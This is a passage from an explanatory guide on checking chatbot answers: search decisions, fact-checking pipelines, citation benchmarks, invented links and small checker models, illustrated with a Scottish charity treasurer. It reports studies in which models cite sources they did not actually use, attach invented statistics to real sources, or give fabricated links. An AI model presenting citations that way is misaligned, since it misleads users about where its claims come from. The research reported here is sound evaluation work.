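| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was choosing when to search. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, gained almost nothing on average from searching every time. According to the hindsight column, searching only where it helped would have raised the average by 0.09, but searching every time raised it by 0.01, so the harmful searches must have lowered it by about 0.08. Both the 0.09 and the 0.08 are probably too high, because the hindsight column is calculated from the better-scoring of two answers, and some of those scored better by luck. Searching also did harm with GPT-OSS-120B. Of the 150 descriptions that already scored well without a search,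 48 got worse with one, while 154 of the other 350 improved.

The search tool in the main setup returned at most five results, each with a title, a short extract and a link. A model that opens the linked pages might make fewer of its good answers worse.

Telling a model to search less can also discourage searches it needs. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on easy, medium and hard tasks with various tools. By default, the models overused the tools. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the instructions described tools as expensive, the models also made fewer calls on hard tasks, where they needed the help. For each one-call reduction per task, a small Qwen3 model lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on the easy tasks and 42 on the hard ones.

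A model's internal state gives a better signal of whether it needs a tool. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this state just before the model began to answer, and used the classifier's prediction to start the reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. Wu and colleagues also found that such a classifier generally predicted need better than the models' own reports. They were much less successful at predicting whether a search would help, which depends on what the search returns as well as what the model knows.

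### Turning a claim into queries

Suppose the treasurer, or a program acting for the treasurer, searches the web to check the claim "The annual return is due ten months after the end of the financial year". A query made from those words doesn't mention Scotland. It also contains the wrong number, which makes it closely match the page for England and Wales.

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a program that has a language model plan several queries covering different aspects of a claim. That helps when a claim has several parts, but this one doesn't mention the charity's location. PASS-FC, an earlier system that Putta and colleagues compare with their own, first rewrites the claim to add details about time and about the people or organisations involved. This would fix the treasurer's query if the conversation had mentioned the charity's name or address. If it hadn't, the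 program would have to ask the treasurer or search for each part of the UK separately. A treasurer who searches in person knows where the charity is, but this helps only if the treasurer adds the location to the query instead of just pasting in the chatbot's sentence.

Mistakes like the treasurer's also occur in tests of real chatbots. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored the answers to 22 questions by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the project, found that many answers were accurate and reliable. But where rules differ between the UK's four nations, several models presented the rules of one part of the country as if they applied everywhere.

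### Choosing and reading pages

A search engine may return thousands of pages, but the checker reads only a handful. To save time, ClaimCheck's public demonstration takes the top three results for each query. A language model then summarises each article's information about the claim and discards unhelpful articles.

Discarding irrelevant pages seems to help more than using only mainstream news. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) built RealTiCheck and tested both filters on benchmark data. Using only mainstream news improved macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each type of verdict equal weight, by 5.9%. Using only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%.

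Neither kind of filter would help the treasurer. The Charity Commission's page is about charities' annual returns and comes from a government regulator. To reject it, a program has to detect the label "Applies to England and Wales", which a short extract or a summary may leave out. OSCR's old notice about the pandemic extension is even harder to reject, because it comes from the right regulator, concerns the right country, and is wrong only because of its date. Full Fact found that some chatbot answers also gave an old policy or figure as if it still applied. A reader who opens a page to check a rule should look for its date and the area it covers before looking for the number.

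### Judging the claim, then stopping

ClaimCheck writes an analysis that combines the supporting and contradicting evidence from the pages, and then a separate step gives a verdict and an explanation. Putta and colleagues measured how much each stage benefits when the model reasons at length before it produces an output. On a sample of 100 claims, ClaimCheck got 75% right with reasoning on throughout. Accuracy fell to 65% without reasoning in the final judgement and to 66% without it in the summaries. Turning it off for query planning or the combined analysis lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 points, which is too small a difference to mean much with 100 claims.

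A cruder method is to count the pages that support each answer. If two pages give ten months and one gives nine, the majority answer is ten. That would be wrong for the treasurer, and more pages would probably make the vote worse, since England and Wales have far more charities than Scotland and presumably more pages about them. Arya and colleagues found that majority voting often did worse than setting some other threshold for the share of evidence that must support a claim. But no threshold fixes the charity example, because the pages are about different charities and don't really disagree. A judge has to recognize that before counting the pages.

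The checker then has to decide whether it has read enough. ClaimCheck's model looks for gaps in the evidence and, if it finds one, writes another query and reads the new results. This works when the gap is obvious. If three pages all give a deadline of ten months, the program would see no obvious gap, so it would stop and return a confident verdict. A search for exceptions to the rule, such as charities with a different deadline, would tell the treasurer more than a fourth page that repeats it.

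### How often web-based checks are right

The usual test for such programs is AVeriTeC, a collection of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. Each claim has one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence (which includes cherry-picking). ClaimCheck gave the right verdict on 76.4% of the 500 claims in the development set. It used Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card, and checking a claim on such a card took 79 seconds on average.

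That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "refuted" would score 61% on this set. Searching does help, though. Without any evidence, Qwen3-4B got only 52.0% right and the much larger GPT-4o 53.2%. The best earlier system, HerO, scored 75.2% with a large model and a ready-made store of articles, so ClaimCheck got just six more of the 500 claims right.

Putta and colleagues also tried GPT-4o with OpenAI's own web search. It scored 74.6% and took about a second per claim. The researchers had limited ClaimCheck's search to pages from before the claim appeared, but they could not do this with OpenAI's search, and it often retrieved the published fact-checks that AVeriTeC's verdicts come from. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o would check a claim that nobody had investigated yet.

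Someone checking an old rumour can legitimately rely on a professional fact-check that settles the question. The same is true of the treasurer, because OSCR published the nine-month rule long ago and the search only has to find it. An unrestricted test is closer to these cases, while a test with a cut-off date is closer to checking a new claim. It is more surprising that GPT-4o still got a quarter of the verdicts wrong when the fact-checks were often in its results.

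Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes another test in which built-in search fell short. Models that relied on memory had macro-F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3, and longer reasoning added little. Performance improved when the researchers supplied high-quality, curated evidence, which again suggests that finding the right page is the hard part.

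New claims are harder to check because nobody has settled them. Over six days, Arya and colleagues had seven professional fact-checkers judge 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old, and compared their verdicts with RealTiCheck's. When the researchers required 75% of the evidence to support a claim, the professionals agreed with 88% of the system's "supported" verdicts (a precision of 0.88). That strict setting suits someone who wants few false acceptances. Requiring only 25% gave the best balance between precision and missing few of the claims the professionals supported, with an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.83. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the F1 score was 0.87.

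The professionals could use only the evidence available at the time, so RealTiCheck's scores measure agreement with their verdicts at that point. Some of those verdicts may have turned out wrong later.

None of these figures can be used directly in the formulas for the value of a check. Those formulas need separate pass rates for right and wrong answers, and a single accuracy figure over four verdicts combines them. Precision is closer to what a user wants, because it is the chance that a "supported" verdict is right, but it depends on what share of the claims were true. The same system would have lower precision on mostly false rumours, even if its pass rates stayed the same.

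### When a search finds nothing

Some searches return no page that supports or contradicts the claim. This counts more against the claim when the search was more likely to find a supporting page if the claim were true.

Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being right and concerns something newspapers would report, such as a minister's resignation last month. Suppose also that a search on such a claim comes up empty 30% of the time when the claim is true and 95% when it is false. By Bayes' rule, an empty search multiplies the odds that the claim is right by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, which lowers its chance of being right from 90% to 74%. If the answer is instead about the year a village hall replaced its roof, a search might come up empty 95% of the time when the claim is true and 99% when it is false. An empty search would then barely change the odds, and the chance that the claim is right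 would stay at almost 90%.

With the earlier losses of 100 for acting on a wrong answer and 20 for abstaining, abstaining is better once the chance of error exceeds 20%. The empty search is therefore a reason to drop the claim about the minister but makes no difference to the claim about the roof. A careless query weakens the evidence in both cases, since it would find nothing whether the claim was true or false. A searcher can test a query by searching in the same way for a similar fact they already know to be true.

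The absence of a fact-check is weak evidence that a claim is true. Arya and colleagues cite research on two large American fact-checkers, Snopes and PolitiFact, which found that only 6.5% of their claims matched between 2016 and 2022. A false claim may be missing from one of these sites only because its staff were busy with other claims.

Some checking programs give the same verdict when they find nothing as when they find a contradiction. SAFE's "not supported" covered both, and RealTiCheck also decides only whether the evidence supports a claim. AVeriTeC has a separate verdict for insufficient evidence, but it applies to just 7% of the development set, which gives developers a reason to ignore it. The final version of Papelo, an entry in a 2024 contest, leaves out both that verdict and "conflicting evidence" because it scored better without them. A user of such a program would not learn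 that a search had found nothing.

Search results are hardest to interpret when a claim is very recent. In the first hours of a false story, a search may return many copies of it and no correction, because nobody has had time to write one. Full Fact (2026) tested chatbots on fake images and false claims that were circulating online, before and after it had published articles about them. Multiple models gave misinformation at both stages. A correction helps only if the model searches, finds it, and gives it more weight than the original story.

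Results were more encouraging in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), which reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by other countries and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote the 30 questions from stories pushed by China, Iran and Russia. One story blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so corrections to some of them had had months to spread, which may partly explain the better results. If a story is only a few hours old, searching again a week later may therefore help more than improving the query.

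## Answers that cite their sources

When a model cites its sources, the reader doesn't have to search for them and only has to check whether each cited page supports its claim. How much this helps depends on how the citations were produced and how often the pages support the claims.

### How a citation gets attached

In the most common design, the model receives numbered passages from a search and adds the number of a passage after each sentence that relies on it. In another design, the model answers from memory, and a program then finds the passage that best matches each sentence and cites it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two designs on 1,000 factual questions, using an early version of ChatGPT. The answers contained about as many of the expected facts either way (40.4% with passages and 38.3% from memory).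 However, the citations supported 73.6% of the sentences when the model cited passages it had been given, and 26.7% when the program added the citations afterwards.

Some systems fall between the two. Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents, first picks the documents to cite, then writes the answer without citations, and then rewrites it with them, according to *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024).

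The interface can also point to an exact passage. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Citations API, a service for developers that marks the cited characters in the source document. This saves the reader from searching a long page, but the marked passage may still not support the claim.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues also introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically, and its two citation measures have become standard. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and whose cited passages, read together, fully support them. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are relevant and belong to a sentence that passes the recall test. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations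 support it without that passage.

Suppose a chatbot gives the Scottish treasurer this invented answer, with letters for the cited pages:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The return is due within nine months of the end of the financial year. | A (gives the nine-month limit) | yes | A |
| OSCR marks a late return in red and keeps the mark for five years. | B (mentions the red mark), C (gives the five years), D (explains how to search the register) | yes | B and C |
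| About 1,300 charities are registered with both regulators. | E (explains double registration but gives no number) | no | none |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 67%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. Pages B and C both count toward precision because the second sentence needs both of them. If the model had left out page C, the second sentence would not be fully supported and page B would no longer count. Recall would then fall to 1/3 and precision to 1/4.

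Neither score measures whether a statement is true. If the first sentence gave ten months and cited the Charity Commission, the scores would stay the same. They are also easy to inflate. Gao and colleagues found that a system that copies the top search result and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness.

### Did the model use the source?

A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite any retrieved page that supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. They count a citation as *faithful* only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and influenced what the model wrote.

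A cited page is weaker evidence if the model chose it because it agrees with an answer the model already had, though a reader who finds the claim there may not care how the model arrived at it. If the treasurer's chatbot already has "ten months" as its answer and searches for a page that matches, it will find the Charity Commission's. Suppose that when the model reads first and answers afterwards, 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones come with a supporting page. The likelihood ratio of a supporting page is then 3. If searching for agreement raises the figure for wrong answers to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5.

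To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues took statements of a few words from Command R+'s cited answers, added each to the end of a different document, and asked the same question again. Adding "Emperor penguin" to the end of a document doesn't make it a source for a claim about penguins, so a model that cites it is probably matching words. When the original statement reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

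Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and got lower figures. When they planted four words in a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited, the citation moved to that passage for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The gap between the two studies doesn't show which model is more faithful, because they also counted differently. Khan and Bhuyan included answers in which the planted words didn't reappear.

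They also added a control that the original test lacked, measuring how often the model cites the same passage with nothing planted in it. This matters a great deal for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited such passages somewhere in 79 to 90% of cases, but it had cited all of them before planting. It cited them for the planted claim in 11 to 20% of cases.

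Khan and Bhuyan's test is good evidence that models choose citations partly by matching words, but weaker evidence that they answer from memory. In one example, a model asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still there. It may well have learned the answer from the Ledger article and cited the wrong source. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered summary does contain the claim's words, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following instructions.

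Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test more directly whether a model answers from memory. They pick a number, often a year, that appears in the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and ask again. The model took the number from the passages if it now gives the false one, and from memory if it repeats the original. Memory accounted for 1.2% of the tested claims with the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 13.3% with Qwen2.5-14B and 15.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100% of claims from memory still carried a citation.

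These rates depend on how implausible the false number is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when a date was moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. Some of the models may therefore have processed the passage but rejected its number as implausible, rather than ignoring the passage. Qwen2.5-7B also usually followed the altered passages even when it could produce the correct number without any passages, doing so on 191 of 220 such claims.

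Comparing a claim with its cited page won't normally reveal that the model answered from memory, because the model picks a page that agrees with the claim. Abbas and colleagues try to confirm this by experiment, but their evidence is less convincing than the argument. They ran four checker models on the altered passages, and none did better than chance at identifying the claims made from memory. But the altered passages contradicted those claims, so a good checker should have caught many of them, and the result mostly shows that these checkers were poor.

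Other tests remove a source or look inside the model. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes one source at a time and records whether the answer or its citations change. Abbas and colleagues found that removal is only a weak guide to whether a claim came from memory, perhaps because a model that loses one passage can get the same fact from another. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses activation patching, which alters individual components inside the model, to find which ones affect its citations.

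### Dead links and invented pages

The most basic citation failure is a link that doesn't open. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried the links from ten models and research agents and found that between 5% and 18% were dead. They then checked whether the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had ever stored a copy of each dead link. They counted those without a copy as invented, and these made up 3 to 13% of all links.

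Rao and colleagues describe these figures as a lower bound, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. But the true figures could also be lower, because the archive doesn't contain every page that ever existed, and a real page it missed counts as invented.

The share of dead links that were invented, rather than pointing to real pages that have since disappeared, varies a lot by product. Google's deep research agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them were invented, the highest rate. OpenAI's gave 41 links per question, with 3.5% of them invented, and about two thirds of its dead links were to real pages that had since disappeared. Every dead link from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models appeared to be invented. Failure rates also vary by subject. In a separate test on experts' questions, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed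 in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

This failure is easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of links confirmed as dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10 to 20% of the links, but most of those sampled worked or were merely blocked. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, ran the same program but kept proposing links the program had flagged.

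### Pages that open but don't support the claim

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions and compared each cited page with its claim. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations, and a program paired every sentence with the pages cited for it. Each pair got three scores: whether the link works, whether the page covers the claim's subject, and whether it supports the facts in the claim. A language model judged subject and support.

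| Model | Reports with valid citations | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
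| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Most failures came at the last step. With GPT-5.4, almost every link worked and about 6% led to pages on the wrong subject, but roughly 46% led to pages on the right subject that didn't support the claim. A reader who only checks whether the page looks relevant would miss these.

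In a further experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited how many times two of the models could use their tools, mainly to search and read. More research went with worse support:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and led to pages on the right subject. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models were overloaded with information.

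A pair scores zero if the page contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. A support score of 48% therefore doesn't mean that 52% of the claims were false, or even that the cited pages contradicted them. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even those the model didn't mean it to support. If longer research produces longer paragraphs, this rule alone could explain part of the fall.

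The judge may not have seen the whole page either. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, for the judgement about subject. They don't mention a cut for the judgement about support, but if they made the same one, any claim that relied on a later part of the page would have failed.

Some of the samples also look small. Several of the success rates, such as 93.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions but possible with 30, so the comparison between models may rest on 30 questions each. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two tool calls matches 11 out of 14. Its overall decline is too large to be due to chance, but the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. All 14 models are older than the current ones, whose citations may be better.

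### One claim in nine

A much larger audit found far fewer unsupported claims. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the summaries Google shows above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced a summary. A language model split the summaries into 98,020 checkable claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page its summary cited.

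The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, including 4.4% that they supported only in broader terms. Another 7.0% of the claims did not appear on any cited page. At least one page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages conflicted on the remaining 1.4%. One contradicted claim was that Artemis II would orbit the Moon. The cited pages described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The true share of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11.0%. Xu and colleagues didn't read pages on social media or YouTube, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also changed after Google wrote its summaries but before the researchers saved the pages. The judge seems to have been reliable, since it agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 verdicts. But the step that split summaries into claims missed about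 17% of the facts, so the audit can't show whether Google's sources supported those.

### Where research agents lose the support

A research agent often consists of several models that pass text to one another, and a claim can lose its source at any step. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced these losses in three leading open-source systems. In the strongest, Nvidia's AI-Q, a searcher summarises pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the report. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

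For each unsupported sentence in a report, Hirsch and colleagues compared what an agent wrote with what it had been given. They separated four errors:

- nothing in the agent's input fully supports the sentence;
- the input supports it, but only through text that had no citation;
- the input had citations, but the agent dropped them all;
- the agent kept some citations but left out others that the sentence needs.

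The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its input didn't support, and the rest were faults in the citations. Many of AI-Q's unsupported sentences therefore had a basis in its notes, which the reader couldn't see. TrajectoryKit's problem was more serious, because 95% of its errors were statements that its input didn't support, and it often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source.

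The 84.7% probably overstates the share of errors the orchestrator was responsible for. The tracing starts with the finished report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake, so when the researcher and the orchestrator both erred, it counts only the orchestrator's mistake. When the two were assessed separately, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%.

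These results also suggest that support might fall as an agent searches more because it has more material to combine, which agents do badly. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15% of cases, while AI-Q's searcher got 62% of sentences wrong when it summarised everything a search returned.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes to AI-Q. They told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation and, separately, replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the source pages. Each fix raised citation recall from 64.5% to almost 70% on 50 questions. The recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so this gain is promising but not certain. The extracts also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%.

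Training can improve citations more. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write research reports, rewarding it partly for citation quality. On a set of scientific questions, its citation precision rose from 53.7% to 91.5% and its recall from 40.3% to 72.2%. OpenAI Deep Research, a far larger commercial system, scored 77.4% and 43.1%. Some of the gain may come from learning what automatic judges score highly, since a judge scored the citations in both training and testing. Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to improve how models choose citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other researchers had trained mainly on correct answers, and none followed planted words detectably less often than the model it started from.

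### Why the rates differ so much

The share of unsupported claims ranges from about a tenth to over nine tenths, depending on the study:

| System | Unit counted | Text compared with it | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | a single fact | every page cited in the summary, in full | 11% |
| 14 models writing research reports | a sentence paired with one cited page | that page, possibly cut short | 23–76% |
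| Three open-source research agents | a sentence that needs a citation | all the pages cited for it | 41–93% |

The choice of unit can produce much of this range without any difference in quality. The treasurer's invented three-sentence answer, for example, contains four single facts: the nine months, the red mark, the five years and the 1,300 charities. The cited pages support three of them, or 75%. Counting whole sentences gives two out of three, or 67%. Counting pairs of sentence and page gives one out of five, or 20%, if the judge requires each page to support the whole sentence. Page A passes, but pages B and C each support only half of their sentence.

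The questions also differ. More than a third of the Google summaries were about sports, where one page often contains the whole answer, while a research report has to combine many pages. The judges also follow different rules. Xu and colleagues accept a page even if it supports the claim only in broader terms, whereas Onweller and colleagues fail any pair the judge is uncertain about.

The treasurer therefore can't use any of these figures to judge how far to trust one particular chatbot's citations. The treasurer would learn more by asking it the usual kind of question and opening the pages cited for 20 sentences. A sample of 20 is enough to distinguish a chatbot whose citations support its claims 90% of the time from one whose citations do so 40% of the time, but not from one at 75%.

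## Models that check a claim against a text

Checking 20 sentences against the pages they cite could take the treasurer an hour. A checker model can compare a thousand claims with their sources for between a few cents and nine dollars, so a company could run one on every answer its chatbot gives. But even the best checkers score only about 80% on the main benchmark, and in ordinary use most of their warnings may be false alarms.

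### The task

Comparing a claim with a text comes from *textual entailment*, an older problem in language research in which a program determines whether one passage implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Most checkers merge the last two outcomes into "unsupported". If a claim gives a deadline of ten months, a page that gives nine months and a page that never mentions deadlines therefore get the same verdict.

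A checker model judges whether the text it receives supports a claim, without testing whether that text is right. It should return "unsupported" for a true claim that the text doesn't back. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) points out that LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark most researchers use, labels such claims "unsupported".

### Training a small checker

A general language model can do this task if someone describes it in the prompt, but in 2024 that was expensive. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) showed that a much smaller model could do nearly as well with the right training examples. Collections of entailment examples already existed, but they were too simple. A sentence in a chatbot's answer often contains several facts, and each may depend on several sentences of the source. Real errors of this kind with human labels were scarce, so the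 researchers had larger models produce artificial ones:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that imply it together but not separately.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words. This document and the claim make a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one of the sentences left out, and then checks that what remains doesn't imply the missing fact. This makes an unsupported example.

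Suppose one fact is that an invented charity, Riverside Trust, must file by 30 September. The two sentences might be "Riverside Trust's financial year ends on 31 December" and "The trust must file within nine months of its year end". If either is removed, the date no longer follows. The two documents look almost alike and the claim is identical, so a model has to use both sentences to get both examples right, and can't rely on matching words or judging how plausible the claim sounds.

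A second method starts from human-written documents. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence, and a program removes the document's sentences one at a time to find which facts lose their support. Together the two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an entailment dataset.

The LLM-AggreFact benchmark measures checkers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates: the share of supported claims that the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Plain accuracy would mislead because the two kinds of claim are rarely equally common. In one part of the benchmark, 92% of the claims are supported, so a checker that passed every claim would have 92% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, the same as guessing. The overall score is the average across the benchmark's datasets, which numbered ten in 2024 and now number eleven.

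MiniCheck's best version had 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scored 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. The same base model scored 61.4% when trained instead on 163,000 ordinary entailment examples, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number. Checking the benchmark's roughly 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

### Checkers that give reasons

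MiniCheck returns only a score, so the user can't see which part of a claim failed. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write a short explanation before its verdict. GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations for the training data, and the researchers kept the roughly 24,000 of 30,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels. ThinknCheck scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 77.4% for a later MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters. A version trained to give only verdicts scored 57.5%.

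That last gap probably exaggerates how much the explanations help. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck writes no explanations and scores far above 57.5%. On a collection of scientific claims, the version without explanations scored 21.7%, well below guessing, which suggests that something else was wrong with it. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) trained ClearCheck, a checker that can answer directly or reason first, and its results were no different either way. ThinknCheck's small lead over MiniCheck is also hard to interpret, because ThinknCheck was trained on data from the development half of the same benchmark. The explanations do at least let a reader see where a verdict went wrong.

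Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters to work through a text sentence by sentence, quote the evidence, name the type of any error, explain it and correct it. To make the training data, they had language models insert a chosen type of error into a summary that the source supported, so they knew the type and the correction in advance. The table illustrates their six error types with invented examples. In these examples, the source states that charities must send OSCR their annual return within nine months of the end of the financial year, and that OSCR marks late returns in red.

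| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong action or relation | Charities must *publish* their return within nine months. |
| Wrong person or thing | Charities must send *the Charity Commission* their return within nine months. |
| Wrong circumstance | The return is due within nine months of the *start* of the financial year. |
| Wrong reference between sentences | *Charities* must file within nine months and mark late returns in red. |
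| Wrong link between events | A return becomes late *because* OSCR marks it in red. |
| Information not in the source | Charities must file within nine months *or pay a fine*. |

Knowing the type of error could help a user decide what to do next. For example, the user can correct a wrong name from the same page, but needs another source to check a fine that the page doesn't mention.

On their own test of 519 texts, the better of the two trained models averaged 92.3% across the error types and error-free texts, while the best general model, GPT-4o, averaged 64.7%. The trained models had a large advantage because the same procedure produced the errors in the training and test texts. When a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, inserted the errors, the trained models scored about 81%. On a collection with human labels, with the error types reduced to error or no error, they barely beat the best general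 model (77.2% against 77.1%). Running the 519 texts cost about $4 with the trained models and $24 with GPT-5.

The newest checkers at the top of LLM-AggreFact are *decision models*, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of producing text, so they give no explanation. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a system their company sells. It asks up to three models questions about each part of a claim and combines the replies by a fixed rule. The table lists the leaderboard scores Hobbs and Hinson recorded in November 2026 alongside the earlier scores. The first two rows cover only ten datasets.

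| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, small | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.02 |
| GPT-4 | not disclosed | 75.3% | $8 |
| MiniCheck, large | 7 billion | 77.4% | not reported |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% | not reported |
| Jev 1.13.0 (decision model) | not disclosed | 78.7% | $0.05 |
| nimble-v4-max (decision model) | 27 billion | 79.5% | not reported |
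| GauntletScore | several models | 79.5% | not reported |

The top scores are too close to guide a choice. Hobbs and Hinson calculate that GauntletScore's figure could be off by a point in either direction, and the five best single models score within one point of each other.

### What a flag means

Suppose a checker is right about 77% of supported claims and 77% of unsupported ones, and 10% of the claims in a chatbot's answers are unsupported. Xu and colleagues found a similar rate, 11%, in Google's summaries. Out of 1,000 claims, the checker flags 77 of the 100 unsupported ones, but it also flags 207 of the 900 supported ones. Only 77 of its 284 flags, or 27%, are right. Of the 716 claims it passes, 23, or about 3%, are unsupported.

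So a claim that passes is considerably more likely than average to be supported, but most flagged claims are supported too. A program that deleted every flagged sentence would remove almost three supported sentences for each unsupported one, so it makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to check the source.

If 40% of the claims were unsupported, which is closer to what the studies of research reports found, 69% of the same checker's flags would be right, and about 17% of the claims it passed would be unsupported.

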